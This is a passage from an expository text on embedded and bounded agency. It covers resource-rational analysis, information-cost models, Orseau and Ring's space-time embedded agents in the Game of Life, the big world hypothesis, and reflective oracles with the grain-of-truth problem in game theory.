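In the sampling example, thinking takes time away from other decisions, and we can work out the value of that time from the table. With the quick action, the best policy yields 52.7 correct choices per 1,000 units of time, so each additional sample uses time worth 0.053 of a correct choice. Going from one sample to three raises the chance of being right by 0.034 but uses time worth 0.105 of a correct choice, so the extra samples are not worth drawing. With the slow action, the best policy yields only 6.07 correct choices in the same time. The two extra samples then use time worth 0.012 of a correct choice and are worth drawing. The value of the time follows from the length of the action and the reward for being right, so we need no separate assumption about mental effort.

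Other models put the cost on information. The researchers Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun assume that an agent has a default tendency p₀ to take each action and pays for departing from it. The agent chooses the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(a) · U(a) − (1/β) · Σ p(a) · log₂[ p(a) / p₀(a) ]

The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures, in bits, how far the agent's choices depart from the default, and 1/β is the utility subtracted for each bit. In the solution, each action's probability is proportional to p₀(a) · 2^(β·U(a)), so the agent favours better actions without always taking the best one.

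Suppose there are two actions with utilities of 1 and 0, and the default is to toss a coin. Always taking the better action would use one bit. If each bit used subtracts 1 from the agent's utility, its net score would be 0, compared with 0.5 for tossing the coin. The agent gets its highest net score, about 0.58, by taking the better action two thirds of the time. If each bit subtracts only 0.5, the agent should take the better action 80% of the time.

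The formula is convenient because it applies to any choice and has a simple solution. But it measures how much the final choice differs from the default, which can have little to do with the work needed to make the choice. In Savage's example of a bet on a remote digit of π, going from a random guess among ten digits to the right answer always takes about 3.3 bits, even though a person would need to do much more work to calculate the trillionth digit than the tenth.

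Physics sets a lower limit on the energy that some kinds of computing use. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of memory releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The limit applies to any machine and doesn't depend on a modeller's choices, but it is far too low to explain when real agents stop thinking. The toy car's 7.5-watt processor could erase more than 10^21 bits a second if it worked at the limit. Its planner stops because of the energy that particular processor uses, and a person planning a route stops long before reaching any thermodynamic limit.

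How a model limits the mind's resources affects its predictions. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, the neuroscientist Wei Ji Ma and the economist Michael Woodford point out that some models give the mind a fixed amount of a resource, while others let it use more at an increasing penalty. If a task suddenly becomes more important, a mind with a fixed amount can only take resources from something else, but a mind that can use more at a penalty can increase the total.

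### Costs chosen to fit the behaviour

If a modeller can choose the cost of thinking freely, she can make many kinds of behaviour look optimal. Someone who gives up on a puzzle after a minute is resource-rational if they find effort unpleasant enough, and so is someone who works on it all night if they mind the effort little enough. Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes, who support this kind of analysis, raised the problem in another commentary. They note that the lifetime definition needs no separate cost term if only time matters. The formula for single decisions adds one, which can represent mental effort but also gives the modeller more freedom to fit the data. They want an independent theory of the cost of effort.

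Lieder and Griffiths agree that such a theory is needed, but deny that modellers can assume whatever limits they like, because resource-rational analysis requires evidence for those limits. They also use the optimality assumption to find hypotheses about how the mind works, not to claim that people are rational. A successful model therefore shows only that the assumption was useful. This answers the charge that they are explaining away human errors, but it also means a good fit to human data does little to support resource rationality as a standard of ideal agency.

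The size-weight illusion shows how much freedom a modeller has. Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues describe an experiment in which people lifted a 250-gram box, first alone and then together with two 30-gram boxes, and reported that the single box felt heavier than all three. Mandelbaum and colleagues argued that no sensible use of limited resources could lead to the belief that one box weighs more than a group that includes it. Lieder and Griffiths replied with a model in which people estimate volume and density separately, pull both estimates towards typical values, and multiply them. With suitable typical values, the model reproduces the illusion. This shows that a rational explanation is possible, but Lieder and Griffiths built the model after they knew the result.

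Predictions made before the data are collected are more convincing than explanations fitted afterwards. A computer search for good strategies in simple gambling problems found one that psychologists had not described. It applies when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the others. A person using it looks only at what each bet pays for the most likely outcome and takes the first bet that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy specifically on the problems where the theory predicted it was best.

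Resource-rational models can also fail. In one common task, people watch a cloud of moving dots and decide whether more of them are moving left or right, earning points for correct answers over many rounds. The model gives the amount of evidence that would earn the most points per second, and people typically wait for more than that. A modeller could add a dislike of errors to explain the delay, but would then need independent evidence of that dislike.

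### Finding the best strategy

Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer can solve large cases. Ideal reasoning about probabilities is often intractable, which is one reason for modelling people as drawing samples. Vul and colleagues report an argument by Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij that even an adequate approximation can take too much computation. *One and Done?* assumes that a person can draw samples with the right probabilities and considers only how many to draw, so its answer would be unworkable if even one good sample took years.

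The search for the best strategy can be intractable too. Lieder and Griffiths answer that individuals don't have to do this search, since evolution and learning do it for them, and that people will only come close to the best strategy. Van Rooij and colleagues have objected to this kind of answer because evolution and learning also have limited time, and calling them adaptive doesn't make an intractable problem solvable. Ma and Woodford add that a learner can never be certain from finite experience how its environment behaves, which may limit how good its strategies become.

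The objection weakens the inference from "this strategy would be optimal" to "people probably use it". It still allows for good strategies, because evolution can improve a strategy without finding the best one, just as the fast Fourier transform was useful for decades without being optimal. The inference is safest for problems that are small, common and old, where natural selection or practice has had many chances to sort better strategies from worse ones.

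Ma and Woodford also doubted that sampling models optimise a trade-off between performance and cost. Lieder and Griffiths replied that the model in *One and Done?* does, because it uses the number of samples that maximises performance minus the cost of time. The anchoring model sets the number of adjustments in the same way. They conceded that a third model uses a fixed number of samples, but described this as a special case in which every strategy has the same cost.

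The reply is correct about the number of samples, but the best strategy in step 3 depends on which strategies the modeller listed in step 2. Someone who plans to take three samples can stop after two if they agree, since the third can't change the majority. In the example above, this happens 58% of the time, so the person reaches the same accuracy with an average of 2.42 samples. This strategy overtakes taking one sample when acting takes about 24 times as long as a sample, not 34. Vul and colleagues tested other flexible stopping rules and found that the best ones still needed very few samples, so their main conclusion survives.

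### Limits that change with use

The formula takes the set of possible strategies H_B as given. Lieder and Griffiths note that brain development, exhaustion and other factors can change a person's limits, and suggest repeating the analysis if the change is large enough. This works well for comparing a child with an adult. In their reply to the commentaries, they welcome such differences as something the theory could explain, because growing up makes more mental operations available and practice can make them less demanding.

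Resource-rational analysis works less well when the thinking itself changes the brain. A child who multiplies numbers in her head instead of using a calculator is slower and makes more mistakes, but each calculation makes the next one easier. The calculator is better for any single calculation, but mental arithmetic might be the better strategy over several years. Lieder and Griffiths allow for this in principle by saying that a decision's value should include any effect on the person's internal state that matters for later decisions. But a modeller then has to predict how each way of thinking will change the brain, which makes the simple formula for a single decision almost as hard to use as the definition for a whole life.

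Kimele Persaud and colleagues describe a related difficulty. Suppose a child with little working memory learns to search for solutions only near her first idea, because she can't keep track of more. At the time, this is the best strategy for the brain she has. When her memory later improves, a wider search would be better. But her habit still works tolerably well, and it isn't clear what would prompt her to look for another, so she may keep using it long afterward.

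## Agents computed by their own environment

Bounded optimality treats the machine as fixed for the agent's whole life, and resource-rational analysis usually takes the brain's limits as given. But an embedded agent's hardware can change, since the world can damage it and the agent's own thinking can wear it out. Orseau and Ring wanted a standard that covers such changes. They start with an agent that has limited resources and can rewrite itself, then let the environment rewrite it too, and finally let the environment do all of the agent's computing.

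### Moving the agent inside

The starting point combines the Legg-Hutter score with bounded optimality. The agent has a fixed number of computing steps per cycle and a fixed number of bits to hold both its code and its memory. In each cycle, its program outputs an action and the program to run in the next cycle. The new program may be the old one with the latest observation written into it, so the agent remembers by rewriting itself. If the program doesn't finish in time, default values replace its output. The best agent is the initial program with the highest expected utility over a whole life, averaged over all computable environments. No computer can evaluate that average exactly, but the best program is an ordinary one that fits on the machine.

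At this stage nothing outside the agent can read or alter its program. Orseau and Ring remove this protection in a version they call space embedding. The agent now only proposes its next program to the environment, which returns the program the agent will run. The returned program may differ from the proposed one.

This is enough to handle the robot at the nuclear disaster site. Suppose the robot works for 20 cycles. Cleaning a radioactive room earns 1 per cycle, but each cycle there carries a 10% chance that radiation scrambles the code and permanently stops the robot. Cleaning a safe room earns 0.5 per cycle. An agent that reasoned like AIXI would expect 20 from the radioactive room. In the space-embedded formula, a program that always cleans the radioactive room scores about 8.8, and one that always cleans safe rooms scores 10. The best program cleans safe rooms for 13 cycles and the radioactive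 room for the last seven, when few cycles remain to be lost, and scores about 11.7.

The formula gets this right because it maximizes only once, when choosing the initial program, whereas AIXI's equation maximizes in every future cycle. After that choice, the formula averages over what the environment might do to the agent, including what the agent's damaged code would do next.

A space-embedded agent's programmers are part of its environment, so it could also predict that they will install better sensors or faster code. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine can't make such predictions. One could let outsiders send a Gödel machine new code with a proof that the code is better, but that covers only the changes the machine accepts.

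Thinking still uses no time or resources in this version, because a separate, unlimited computer runs the agent's code and returns the result at once. Orseau and Ring therefore add space-time embedding, in which the environment itself runs the code. The agent no longer needs a separate time limit, because the environment determines how much computing it gets. In the Heating Up game, the processor's heat is now part of the environment, so the program that overheats scores lower than the one that stays cool, even if both would output the same code for the box. The agent might also improve the physical device it runs on.

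The final definition is shorter than AIXI's:

π* = argmax_{π₁ in Π_l} V(π₁)

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_{πₜ in Π} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Actions and percepts no longer appear. πₜ is everything in the agent's part of the world at time t, code and memory together, and Π is the set of all possible contents. ρ is the probability that the world produces πₜ given the agent's history so far. The utility function u scores that history between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ add up to 1, which keeps the total finite. V is the sum of this weighted utility over the rest of the agent's existence.

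Orseau and Ring had to set only one limit by hand, the maximum length l of the initial program. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long, because the agent has learned nothing about its environment at the start and could always use more built-in preparation. In practice, l is the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. It applies only to the initial program, and the agent may later grow to any size the environment allows.

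### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules are enough to build a universal computer out of live cells. They also allow gliders, patterns of five live cells that travel diagonally across the grid.

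The agent is a square of cells, and its initial program is the square's starting pattern. The cells around it may be in any state. Part of the agent's pattern is its "heart", and the utility is 1 while the heart keeps its shape and 0 afterwards. The best initial pattern is therefore the one whose heart survives for the most steps on average. A glider from outside can destroy the heart. Orseau and Ring suggest that a large enough agent may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently.

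The agent may also not need to think. In Life, a pattern of seven live cells called an eater absorbs a glider that arrives on the right path, then returns to its original shape. If gliders come only along a few known paths, a heart could survive behind a row of eaters. The definition would rank this agent above a clever one that sometimes dodged too late. Whether the best agent is intelligent depends on how varied the dangers are, which ρ has to specify.

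The utility function belongs to whoever is judging, as in Russell and Subramanian's work, so the agent doesn't have to represent the heart as a goal. The judge also partly chooses where the agent is located, because the agent and its heart may drift away from their original cells, and the agent's pattern may mix with the surroundings until no clear boundary remains. Orseau and Ring allow πₜ to include the entire grid after the first step, with a utility function that counts every live cell, in which case the "agent" is just the part of the world's initial state that somebody was free to set.

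A square of 100 by 100 cells has finitely many possible initial patterns (2^10,000), so at least one has the highest score. But no program can determine, for every pattern, whether its heart will survive forever. Life can run any computer program, so a program that could do this would also solve the halting problem.

### No agent is best in every environment

An environment that contains the agent's code can treat agents differently even when they behave the same way. Orseau and Ring use this to show that no agent can match every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

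Leike and Hutter's argument about Pareto optimality also used environments that single out one policy, but those could treat it differently only after it acted differently from its rival. An environment that reads code can punish a program without any such difference. If someone gave the punished program an extra line that had no effect, the new program would behave identically but receive the full reward. Somewhat similarly, many virus scanners delete any file whose bytes match an entry on a list, whatever the file would have done.

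Acting at random doesn't help either, because an environment that recognises the agent's code can punish a random agent as well. Randomness can help against an environment that only exploits predictable actions. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes another of Orseau and Ring's constructions, an environment that can alter the agent's memory. Any deterministic agent that learns from rewards gets nothing there, while one that picks randomly between two actions gets an average reward of 1/2.

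The result rules out the kind of guarantee that Lattimore proved for his exploring agent, which covered every computable environment. It doesn't affect the definition of π*, which only requires the best average under ρ. Under a universal prior, the punishing environments hardly matter for a complicated program. An environment that singles out a program whose shortest description is 1,000 bits has to contain a description of that program, so its weight is at most about 2^−1,000. But Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior gave one hostile environment about 99% of the weight, and Orseau and Ring's definition allows a ρ that gives that much weight to an environment that punishes a particular program.

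### Who makes the choice

In the final definition, the environment computes whatever the agent does. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that write the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise "genuine choice". They add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the world's initial conditions ultimately produced the agent.

The heart agent still decides things in the everyday sense. It may detect a glider and move left or right depending on where the glider is heading. But the definition compares initial patterns, each considered together with all the moves it will ever make, rather than individual moves such as left and right.

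This avoids Emmy's division by zero, because nobody has to ask what would follow from an action that the agent is certain not to take. But the problem returns for the programmer, who lives in the same world as the agent. If she knows herself well enough to be certain which program she will write, she has the same difficulty evaluating the others. The definition avoids this by letting the theorist set π₁ before the world starts running, so although the agent is fully embedded, the person choosing it acts as if from outside the world, like Alexei.

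Orseau and Ring treat self-reference similarly. An embedded agent changes the world by computing, so when it calculates the effects of its actions, it should include the effects of that calculation. They don't require the agent to do this in any particular way. They score every program, and the best one deals with self-reference to whatever extent raises its score.

That is a legitimate way to define a standard, but it gives little help to someone who has to write the program. Suppose a robot must press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will have the same goal and make sure that somebody presses the button, so it can safely wait. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the robot never presses the button. Logicians call this the procrastination paradox. The definition correctly gives the robot a score of zero for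 this task, but it doesn't tell a programmer how an agent can trust its later versions without procrastinating forever or running into the Löbian obstacle that affects the Gödel machine.

### Too few assumptions

Wyeth and Hutter grant that the space-time-embedded agent seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but the model assumes so little that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. Its equation could just as well be used to score a crystal or a row of eaters.

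Hibbard objects more specifically that the equation contains ρ, but the theory has no method for working out its values, so it can't be the basis of a solution. Orseau and Ring had admitted that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", which they describe as the universe in which we live. Bounded optimality similarly lacks a method for working out its distribution of tasks, but an engineer can at least measure the machine separately. In Orseau and Ring's theory, a single distribution, ρ, has to cover the machine, the tasks and everything that might happen to the machine.

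One proposal is to use a universal prior for ρ, adjusted for whatever we already know. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2014) works out a version for human beings. Leuenberger treats πₜ as a snapshot of a brain and defines its utility as the pleasure in that snapshot minus the suffering. He adjusts the prior only for the brain's present state a. With a suitable choice of the weights γ, a possible state b counts roughly in proportion to 2^−K(b|a), where K(b|a) is the length of the shortest program that produces b from a.

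This makes the equation definite, but K(b|a) is uncomputable, and its value depends on the choice of reference machine. It also changes what the agent is maximising. States now count for more when they have a short description in terms of the present one, whether or not they are likely to occur in the ordinary sense, and few people would accept that without further argument.

Hibbard's alternative is an agent that learns how valuable its actions are from a record of what it did and how well things went. A slow agent can't simulate what it would compute on a faster machine, because the world would change before the simulation finished. But it can notice that actions which gained it more computing power usually led to better results. Hibbard compares this to chess, where Diogo Ferreira found an approximate relation between a program's playing strength and how many moves ahead it searches. A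 programmer can use the relation to predict how well a program with a deeper search will play before building it. Hibbard makes the agent much closer to something an engineer could approximate, but does so by bringing back the actions and observations that Orseau and Ring had removed.

Wyeth thinks critics demand a great deal when they ask for a complete theory of embedded agency. Such a theory would have to be something like an optimal program for a given physical machine, and even an approximate answer would seem to solve AI in practice. He prefers to ask how an embedded agent should act if it had unlimited computing power. But every agent in a universe with limited computing power is itself limited, so the result might be a "theory of nothing". A theorist could consider what happens as computing power grows, but the answer may depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than its environment's.

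An experiment by Hibbard shows how much relative power can matter. Two programs repeatedly played matching pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. Each program used a table to learn its opponent's habits. The tables started at the same length, but the winner's grew and the loser's shrank. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually had all the memory and the other never recovered. The contest became stable only when the programs made random choices more often. In a game like this, it isn't enough to know that both players will have a great deal of memory.

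### Could anything have selected the best agent?

Any definition that picks out the best of all candidates faces a further objection. An embedded agent should be able to reason about where it came from. Suppose that one of the 2^10,000 patterns in the Game of Life really is the best and is also a good reasoner. It realises that selecting it for being the best would have required generating, scoring and comparing every candidate, which would take more resources than its world contains. So it concludes that it is probably the product of a messy process, and that its behaviour is not the solution of a neat equation. This reasoning seems sound, but the conclusion is false for this agent.

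People who accept the argument conclude that theorists should define when an embedded agent is good enough and study processes that could actually produce one, such as evolution or neural network training. John Wentworth started a project of this kind, called selection theorems, but has mostly abandoned it.

The theory sets no limit on the environment's resources, so a world could be rich enough for a literal search through every candidate, and an agent there might correctly infer that it had won. But a richer world also contains stronger strategies. AIXI is the best agent when its rivals can only encounter computable environments. A world where some parts can do what AIXI does has uncomputable regularities to exploit, and AIXI searches only computable hypotheses. A stronger agent defined for that world would face the same problem in a world that could compute it.

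A search also doesn't have to try every candidate. Russell and Subramanian's table method found the mail sorter's best list of networks without scoring every list, by exploiting the problem's structure. The mail sorter would be wrong to conclude from the number of possible lists that it couldn't be running the best one. A physical process can therefore select the best agent for small or well-understood problems. The objection is more persuasive for a general agent in a complicated world, where nobody knows of such a shortcut.

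Even there, the agent's mistake doesn't show that the definition is incoherent. A lottery winner who had been almost certain she would lose reasoned correctly, though her conclusion turned out to be false. Similarly, the best agent could be the product of chance and be right to think this improbable. Orseau and Ring only define which program is best and don't claim that anything selected it.

Another reply distinguishes the ideal agent from the physical system that tries to act like it. A brain can think about π although no neuron contains all its digits, and a pocket calculator made of imperfect parts can do exact arithmetic. The ideal agent might likewise be an abstract computation that a physical system roughly approximates. That system could reason about how to approximate the ideal better without believing that it is the ideal. This works only if something in the world can reason usefully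 about what the ideal would do, which is hard to arrange for an ideal as far from computable as AIXI.

A reader who commented on *Embedded World-Models*, an essay about Emmy's difficulty in modelling a world larger than herself, is more sceptical and argues that coming to terms with embeddedness will inevitably make theories of AIXI's general type irrelevant or useless. The selection argument gives this view some support, because it shows that knowing which candidate is best does little to help us predict which agents we will meet. But a theory of good-enough agents needs a threshold, and as the example of Simon's house seller showed, a threshold does little to distinguish between agents on the same side of it.

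### The big world hypothesis

In machine learning, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis is that the world is larger than any agent in it, so an agent may lack the capacity to learn the ideal solution to its problem. Such an agent should keep adjusting an approximate solution to suit its current circumstances.

Earlier work usually imposed the limit by hand, for example by restricting how much data a learning program could store. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, derive it from embedding. Their environment has to be universal (able to simulate any algorithm) and local (every cell follows the same rule, and its next state depends only on a finite neighbourhood). The Game of Life has both properties. A cell's state one step ahead depends on a 3 by 3 block of cells, and its state ten steps ahead depends on a 21 by 21 block, so predicting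 further ahead requires information about a larger region.

The agent is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states, which occupies some of the cells. It reads an input, produces an output and updates its internal state, much as a neural network receives data, gives an answer and adjusts its weights. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary learning agent that observes only part of its environment, provided that everything that can affect its internal state passes through the input cells. The layout of the cells then determines the boundary between agent and environment, which Orseau and Ring allowed to dissolve. A glider that hits the agent also counts as an input, even though the resulting update may destroy the agent.

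An agent computed by its own environment is limited however large it is. An agent made of ten binary cells has only 1,024 possible states, so if its input doesn't change, it must repeat itself within 1,024 steps, while the world around it can keep producing new patterns forever. The agent also has a minimum size, and the world may need many steps to simulate one step of the agent. It therefore can't observe the world in full detail or react at the world's speed.

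### Complex but predictable behaviour

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity. They record the inputs and outputs at each time t as the agent's behaviour bₜ. Interactivity over the next T steps is

I = K(bₜ…bₜ₊T₋₁) − K(bₜ…bₜ₊T₋₁ | b₀…bₜ₋₁)

The first term is the Kolmogorov complexity of the future behaviour, and the second is its complexity given the past behaviour. An agent that outputs only zeros has an interactivity near zero because both terms are small. An agent that outputs the results of coin tosses also scores near zero, because 1,000 future tosses take about 1,000 bits to describe with or without the earlier ones. An agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex but can be described briefly given its past.

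Their first theorem puts the highest interactivity an agent can achieve between a fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, up to constants. They support the lower bound by describing an agent that stores part of its history and uses its remaining capacity to search for high-scoring outputs. For the upper bound, they argue that an agent can't generate behaviour more complex than itself.

The upper limit is convincing for an agent that sees only its own outputs. But the definition also counts inputs from the world as behaviour. Suppose a transmitter keeps repeating the same million random digits to a tiny agent that ignores them. The next million inputs take about a million bits to describe on their own, but hardly any given the earlier ones. The agent's interactivity is then about a million bits, far above its capacity. To exclude this case, the theorem would need to restrict the inputs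 or use a definition that counts only what the agent does.

Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable, so the working version of interactivity uses prediction errors. The agent includes a predictor of its own future behaviour. One copy of the predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. The agent tries to behave in ways that its predictor can't yet predict but can learn to predict.

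Lewandowski and colleagues tested this without an outside world. At each step, the agent's only input was its previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network chose the next action. The network simulated ten actions ahead, compared the two predictors' errors, and adjusted its weights to widen the gap. The agent then took one action, and the real predictor learned from the result.

The experiments compared deep linear networks with deep ReLU networks. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies and adds, so all the layers together are equivalent to one. A deep ReLU network also replaces negative numbers with zero between layers, which lets it represent far more functions. The linear networks sustained their interactivity. Their actions formed a shifting wave that a fixed linear predictor could track for a short time and one that kept learning could track throughout. The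 ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed, and their actions had no structure that the predictor could learn.

Making the linear networks wider raised their interactivity slightly, and making them deeper raised it a lot. Adding layers of the same width doesn't let a linear network represent any new functions, so the gain from depth can't come from more complex functions. Lewandowski and colleagues attribute it to extra layers letting learning change the overall function faster. So the experiment is about the speed of adaptation more than the memory limits in the theorem.

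The comparison may also favour linear networks. The predictor was linear in both cases, so it probably learned the behaviour of linear networks better. The networks had at most four layers, but training worked through ten simulated actions at a time, which made them behave like networks of up to 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the instability this caused could explain part of the ReLU networks' failure.

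### Does an embedded agent have to keep learning?

According to the second theorem in *The World Is Bigger!*, an agent that seeks interactivity is limited by its capacity, and if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. Together, these two results are meant to capture the big world hypothesis, that the best use of a limited agent is to keep adapting.

For an agent with a predictor, much of the proof that it must keep learning follows from the choice of goal. The score is the frozen predictor's error minus the learning predictor's error. If the learning predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and the score is zero. This is true in a world of any size, whether or not the agent is embedded in it. The proof needs a little more argument when the predictor keeps learning but the agent's way of choosing actions stays fixed. The agent's behaviour then follows a fixed rule, which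 the predictor can eventually learn, so the score again falls to zero.

With a different goal, an agent may lose nothing by staying as it is. A heart behind a row of eaters can survive as long as the gliders keep to their usual paths. Russell and Subramanian's best sequence of networks remains the best if letters keep arriving in the same pattern. Both agents are limited by their size, but neither has to learn. Showing that ordinary goals require continual learning would take evidence that the world keeps changing in ways that the agent can learn and that matter for its goal.

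For simple automata, the proof counts an agent as having stopped learning only if its internal state never changes again, so even a clock counts as still learning. So does an agent that stores 1,000 random digits and reads them out in a loop, although the only thing that changes inside it is a counter marking its place. Its future behaviour takes about 1,000 bits to describe, or very few for someone who has heard the loop once, so under the original definition it scores close to the maximum that an agent of its size could get from its own outputs. The version based on prediction errors handles this better, because the score falls to zero once the frozen predictor has memorised the loop.

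Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and adaptability a thesis because of its "speculative and philosophical nature". They also speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour at or below that level, including behaviour that earns the most reward. The loop is a counterexample under the original definition of interactivity, since it sustains nearly 1,000 bits and can't learn to do anything else.

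## Reflective oracles, unlimited agents that can model themselves

A small agent can never predict everything in a large world, but some difficulties of being embedded have little to do with the agent's size or speed. Radiation can corrupt a robot's actions no matter how fast its processor is, and an agent that plays against a copy of itself has to work out what its own choice indicates about the copy's. These difficulties remain even when an embedded agent has unlimited computation, and Wyeth asks how such an agent should act.

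As computing power grows, the answer may depend on how the agent's power grows relative to that of its world. Suppose programs A and B play matching pennies, and each tries to simulate the other before choosing heads or tails. A program that runs out of time plays heads. If A always has ten times as much time as B, A can finish its simulation and win every round, however much time B has. If B always has ten times as much time as A, B wins every round. The winner depends on the ratio between their computing times, even as both grow without limit.

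Most work on Wyeth's question assumes that the agents are equally powerful. It relies on an imaginary device, the reflective oracle, that lets them predict one another.

### A program that does the opposite

If A and B have equal power, simulation fails even at unlimited speed, because A simulates B simulating A and neither ever finishes. Suppose some other method told each player what the other was going to do, and that A wins when the sides match and B wins when they differ. If B is about to play heads, A plays heads. B predicts this and switches to tails, so A switches to tails too, and so on. No pair of definite choices works, because the loser would have switched if it had predicted correctly. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program halts, doesn't help either, because A and B would have to consult it, and it can't answer questions about programs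 that do.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solved this problem by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. Each question names a program T, an input x and a probability p, and asks whether T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The program can toss coins, and it can consult the same oracle. In a later version of the definition, which also covers programs that may run forever, an oracle O is reflective if

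P(T(x) = 1) > p implies that O answers 1

P(T(x) = 0) > 1 − p implies that O answers 0

In all other cases, O may give either answer or pick one at random, with whatever odds make its answers consistent. These cases occur when the probability is exactly p, and can also occur when T might never finish.

A program can ask a reflective oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1 (for yes), the program would always output 0, and if it always answered 0, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers 1 half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle is allowed to randomise in that case, so there is no contradiction. Every reflective oracle has to answer this question with even odds. If the program asked about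 a probability of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

A program can use the oracle to find another program's probabilities to any precision. It queries the oracle about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. However, it can't determine whether a probability is exactly 1/2, and it can't use the oracle to decide whether programs halt. Suppose a program outputs 1 if a certain search ends and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 if the search ends, but it may also answer 1 if the search never ends, so an answer of 1 doesn't show whether the search ends.

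### One question per decision

An agent can choose between two actions by asking the oracle a single question. In an example from *Reflective Oracles*, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. With utilities of 1 and 0.75, the agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

It then asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. The oracle has to answer 0, so the agent takes action 0. The agent never simulates the world, so it can't get stuck in a loop when the world contains other agents that reason the same way.

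In matching pennies, A's question to the oracle depends on what B will do, and B's question depends on what A will do. If B were more likely to play heads than tails, the oracle's answer would make A play heads, and its answer to B would then make B play tails, which contradicts the assumption. The only consistent answers make both players toss fair coins. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium. Classical game theory has to list the players separately from the rest of the game, but these agents treat an opponent as an ordinary part of the environment.

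They also proved that every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. One reflective oracle makes them both keep left, another makes them both keep right, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. The choice of oracle is therefore as arbitrary as the choice of reference machine in AIXI. The drivers also need to share an oracle, since one using the "left" oracle could crash into one using the "right" oracle.

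In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. They think the assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that models itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture, who may have learned to settle the questions put to the oracle in the same way.

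### The grain of truth problem

Ordinary AIXI can't consider a world that contains AIXI, but reflective AIXI considers every program that can call a reflective oracle. It also weighs these hypotheses and chooses the best action using programs that can call the oracle. A world that contains reflective AIXI is therefore among its hypotheses, and the learning problem is realizable.

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) gives the example of an environment that always outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. Anybody could set up such an environment for a real predictor. A predictor with a reflective oracle learns to give each bit a probability of 1/2. This is correct because neither bit is then less likely, so the oracle's random answers determine the environment's output.

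This approach also solved an old problem in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players who repeat a known game indefinitely will come close to playing a Nash equilibrium, as long as each gave some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet because the others are also Bayesian, so their strategies depend on their own beliefs.

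*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that meets this requirement. Each strategy cooperates until a particular round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A Bayesian player who expects an opponent from this set will choose a strategy from the set. But if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best strategy may no longer be in the set. Adding that best strategy changes what players should expect, which can make another strategy best. Before reflective oracles, theorists knew of only small sets that avoided this problem. The set of strategies that programs can carry out with a reflective oracle includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about strategies in the set.

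Wyeth and colleagues used this set to prove that Bayesian players who know the game come close to an equilibrium. If they play matching pennies and care mostly about the next round, they toss nearly fair coins. This is surprising because a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless two actions have exactly the same value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had proved that if one adds a small random amount to each payoff, exact ties almost never occur and the players fail to learn to predict each other. Their argument doesn't apply here because the oracle affects the players' beliefs and can adjust them until the two actions are exactly tied, which nothing does for real players.

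If the players don't know what game they are in, Bayesian reasoning can fail even with a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the other always plays heads. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. But both have dogmatic priors that assign a high probability to hell if they deviate, so they never try.

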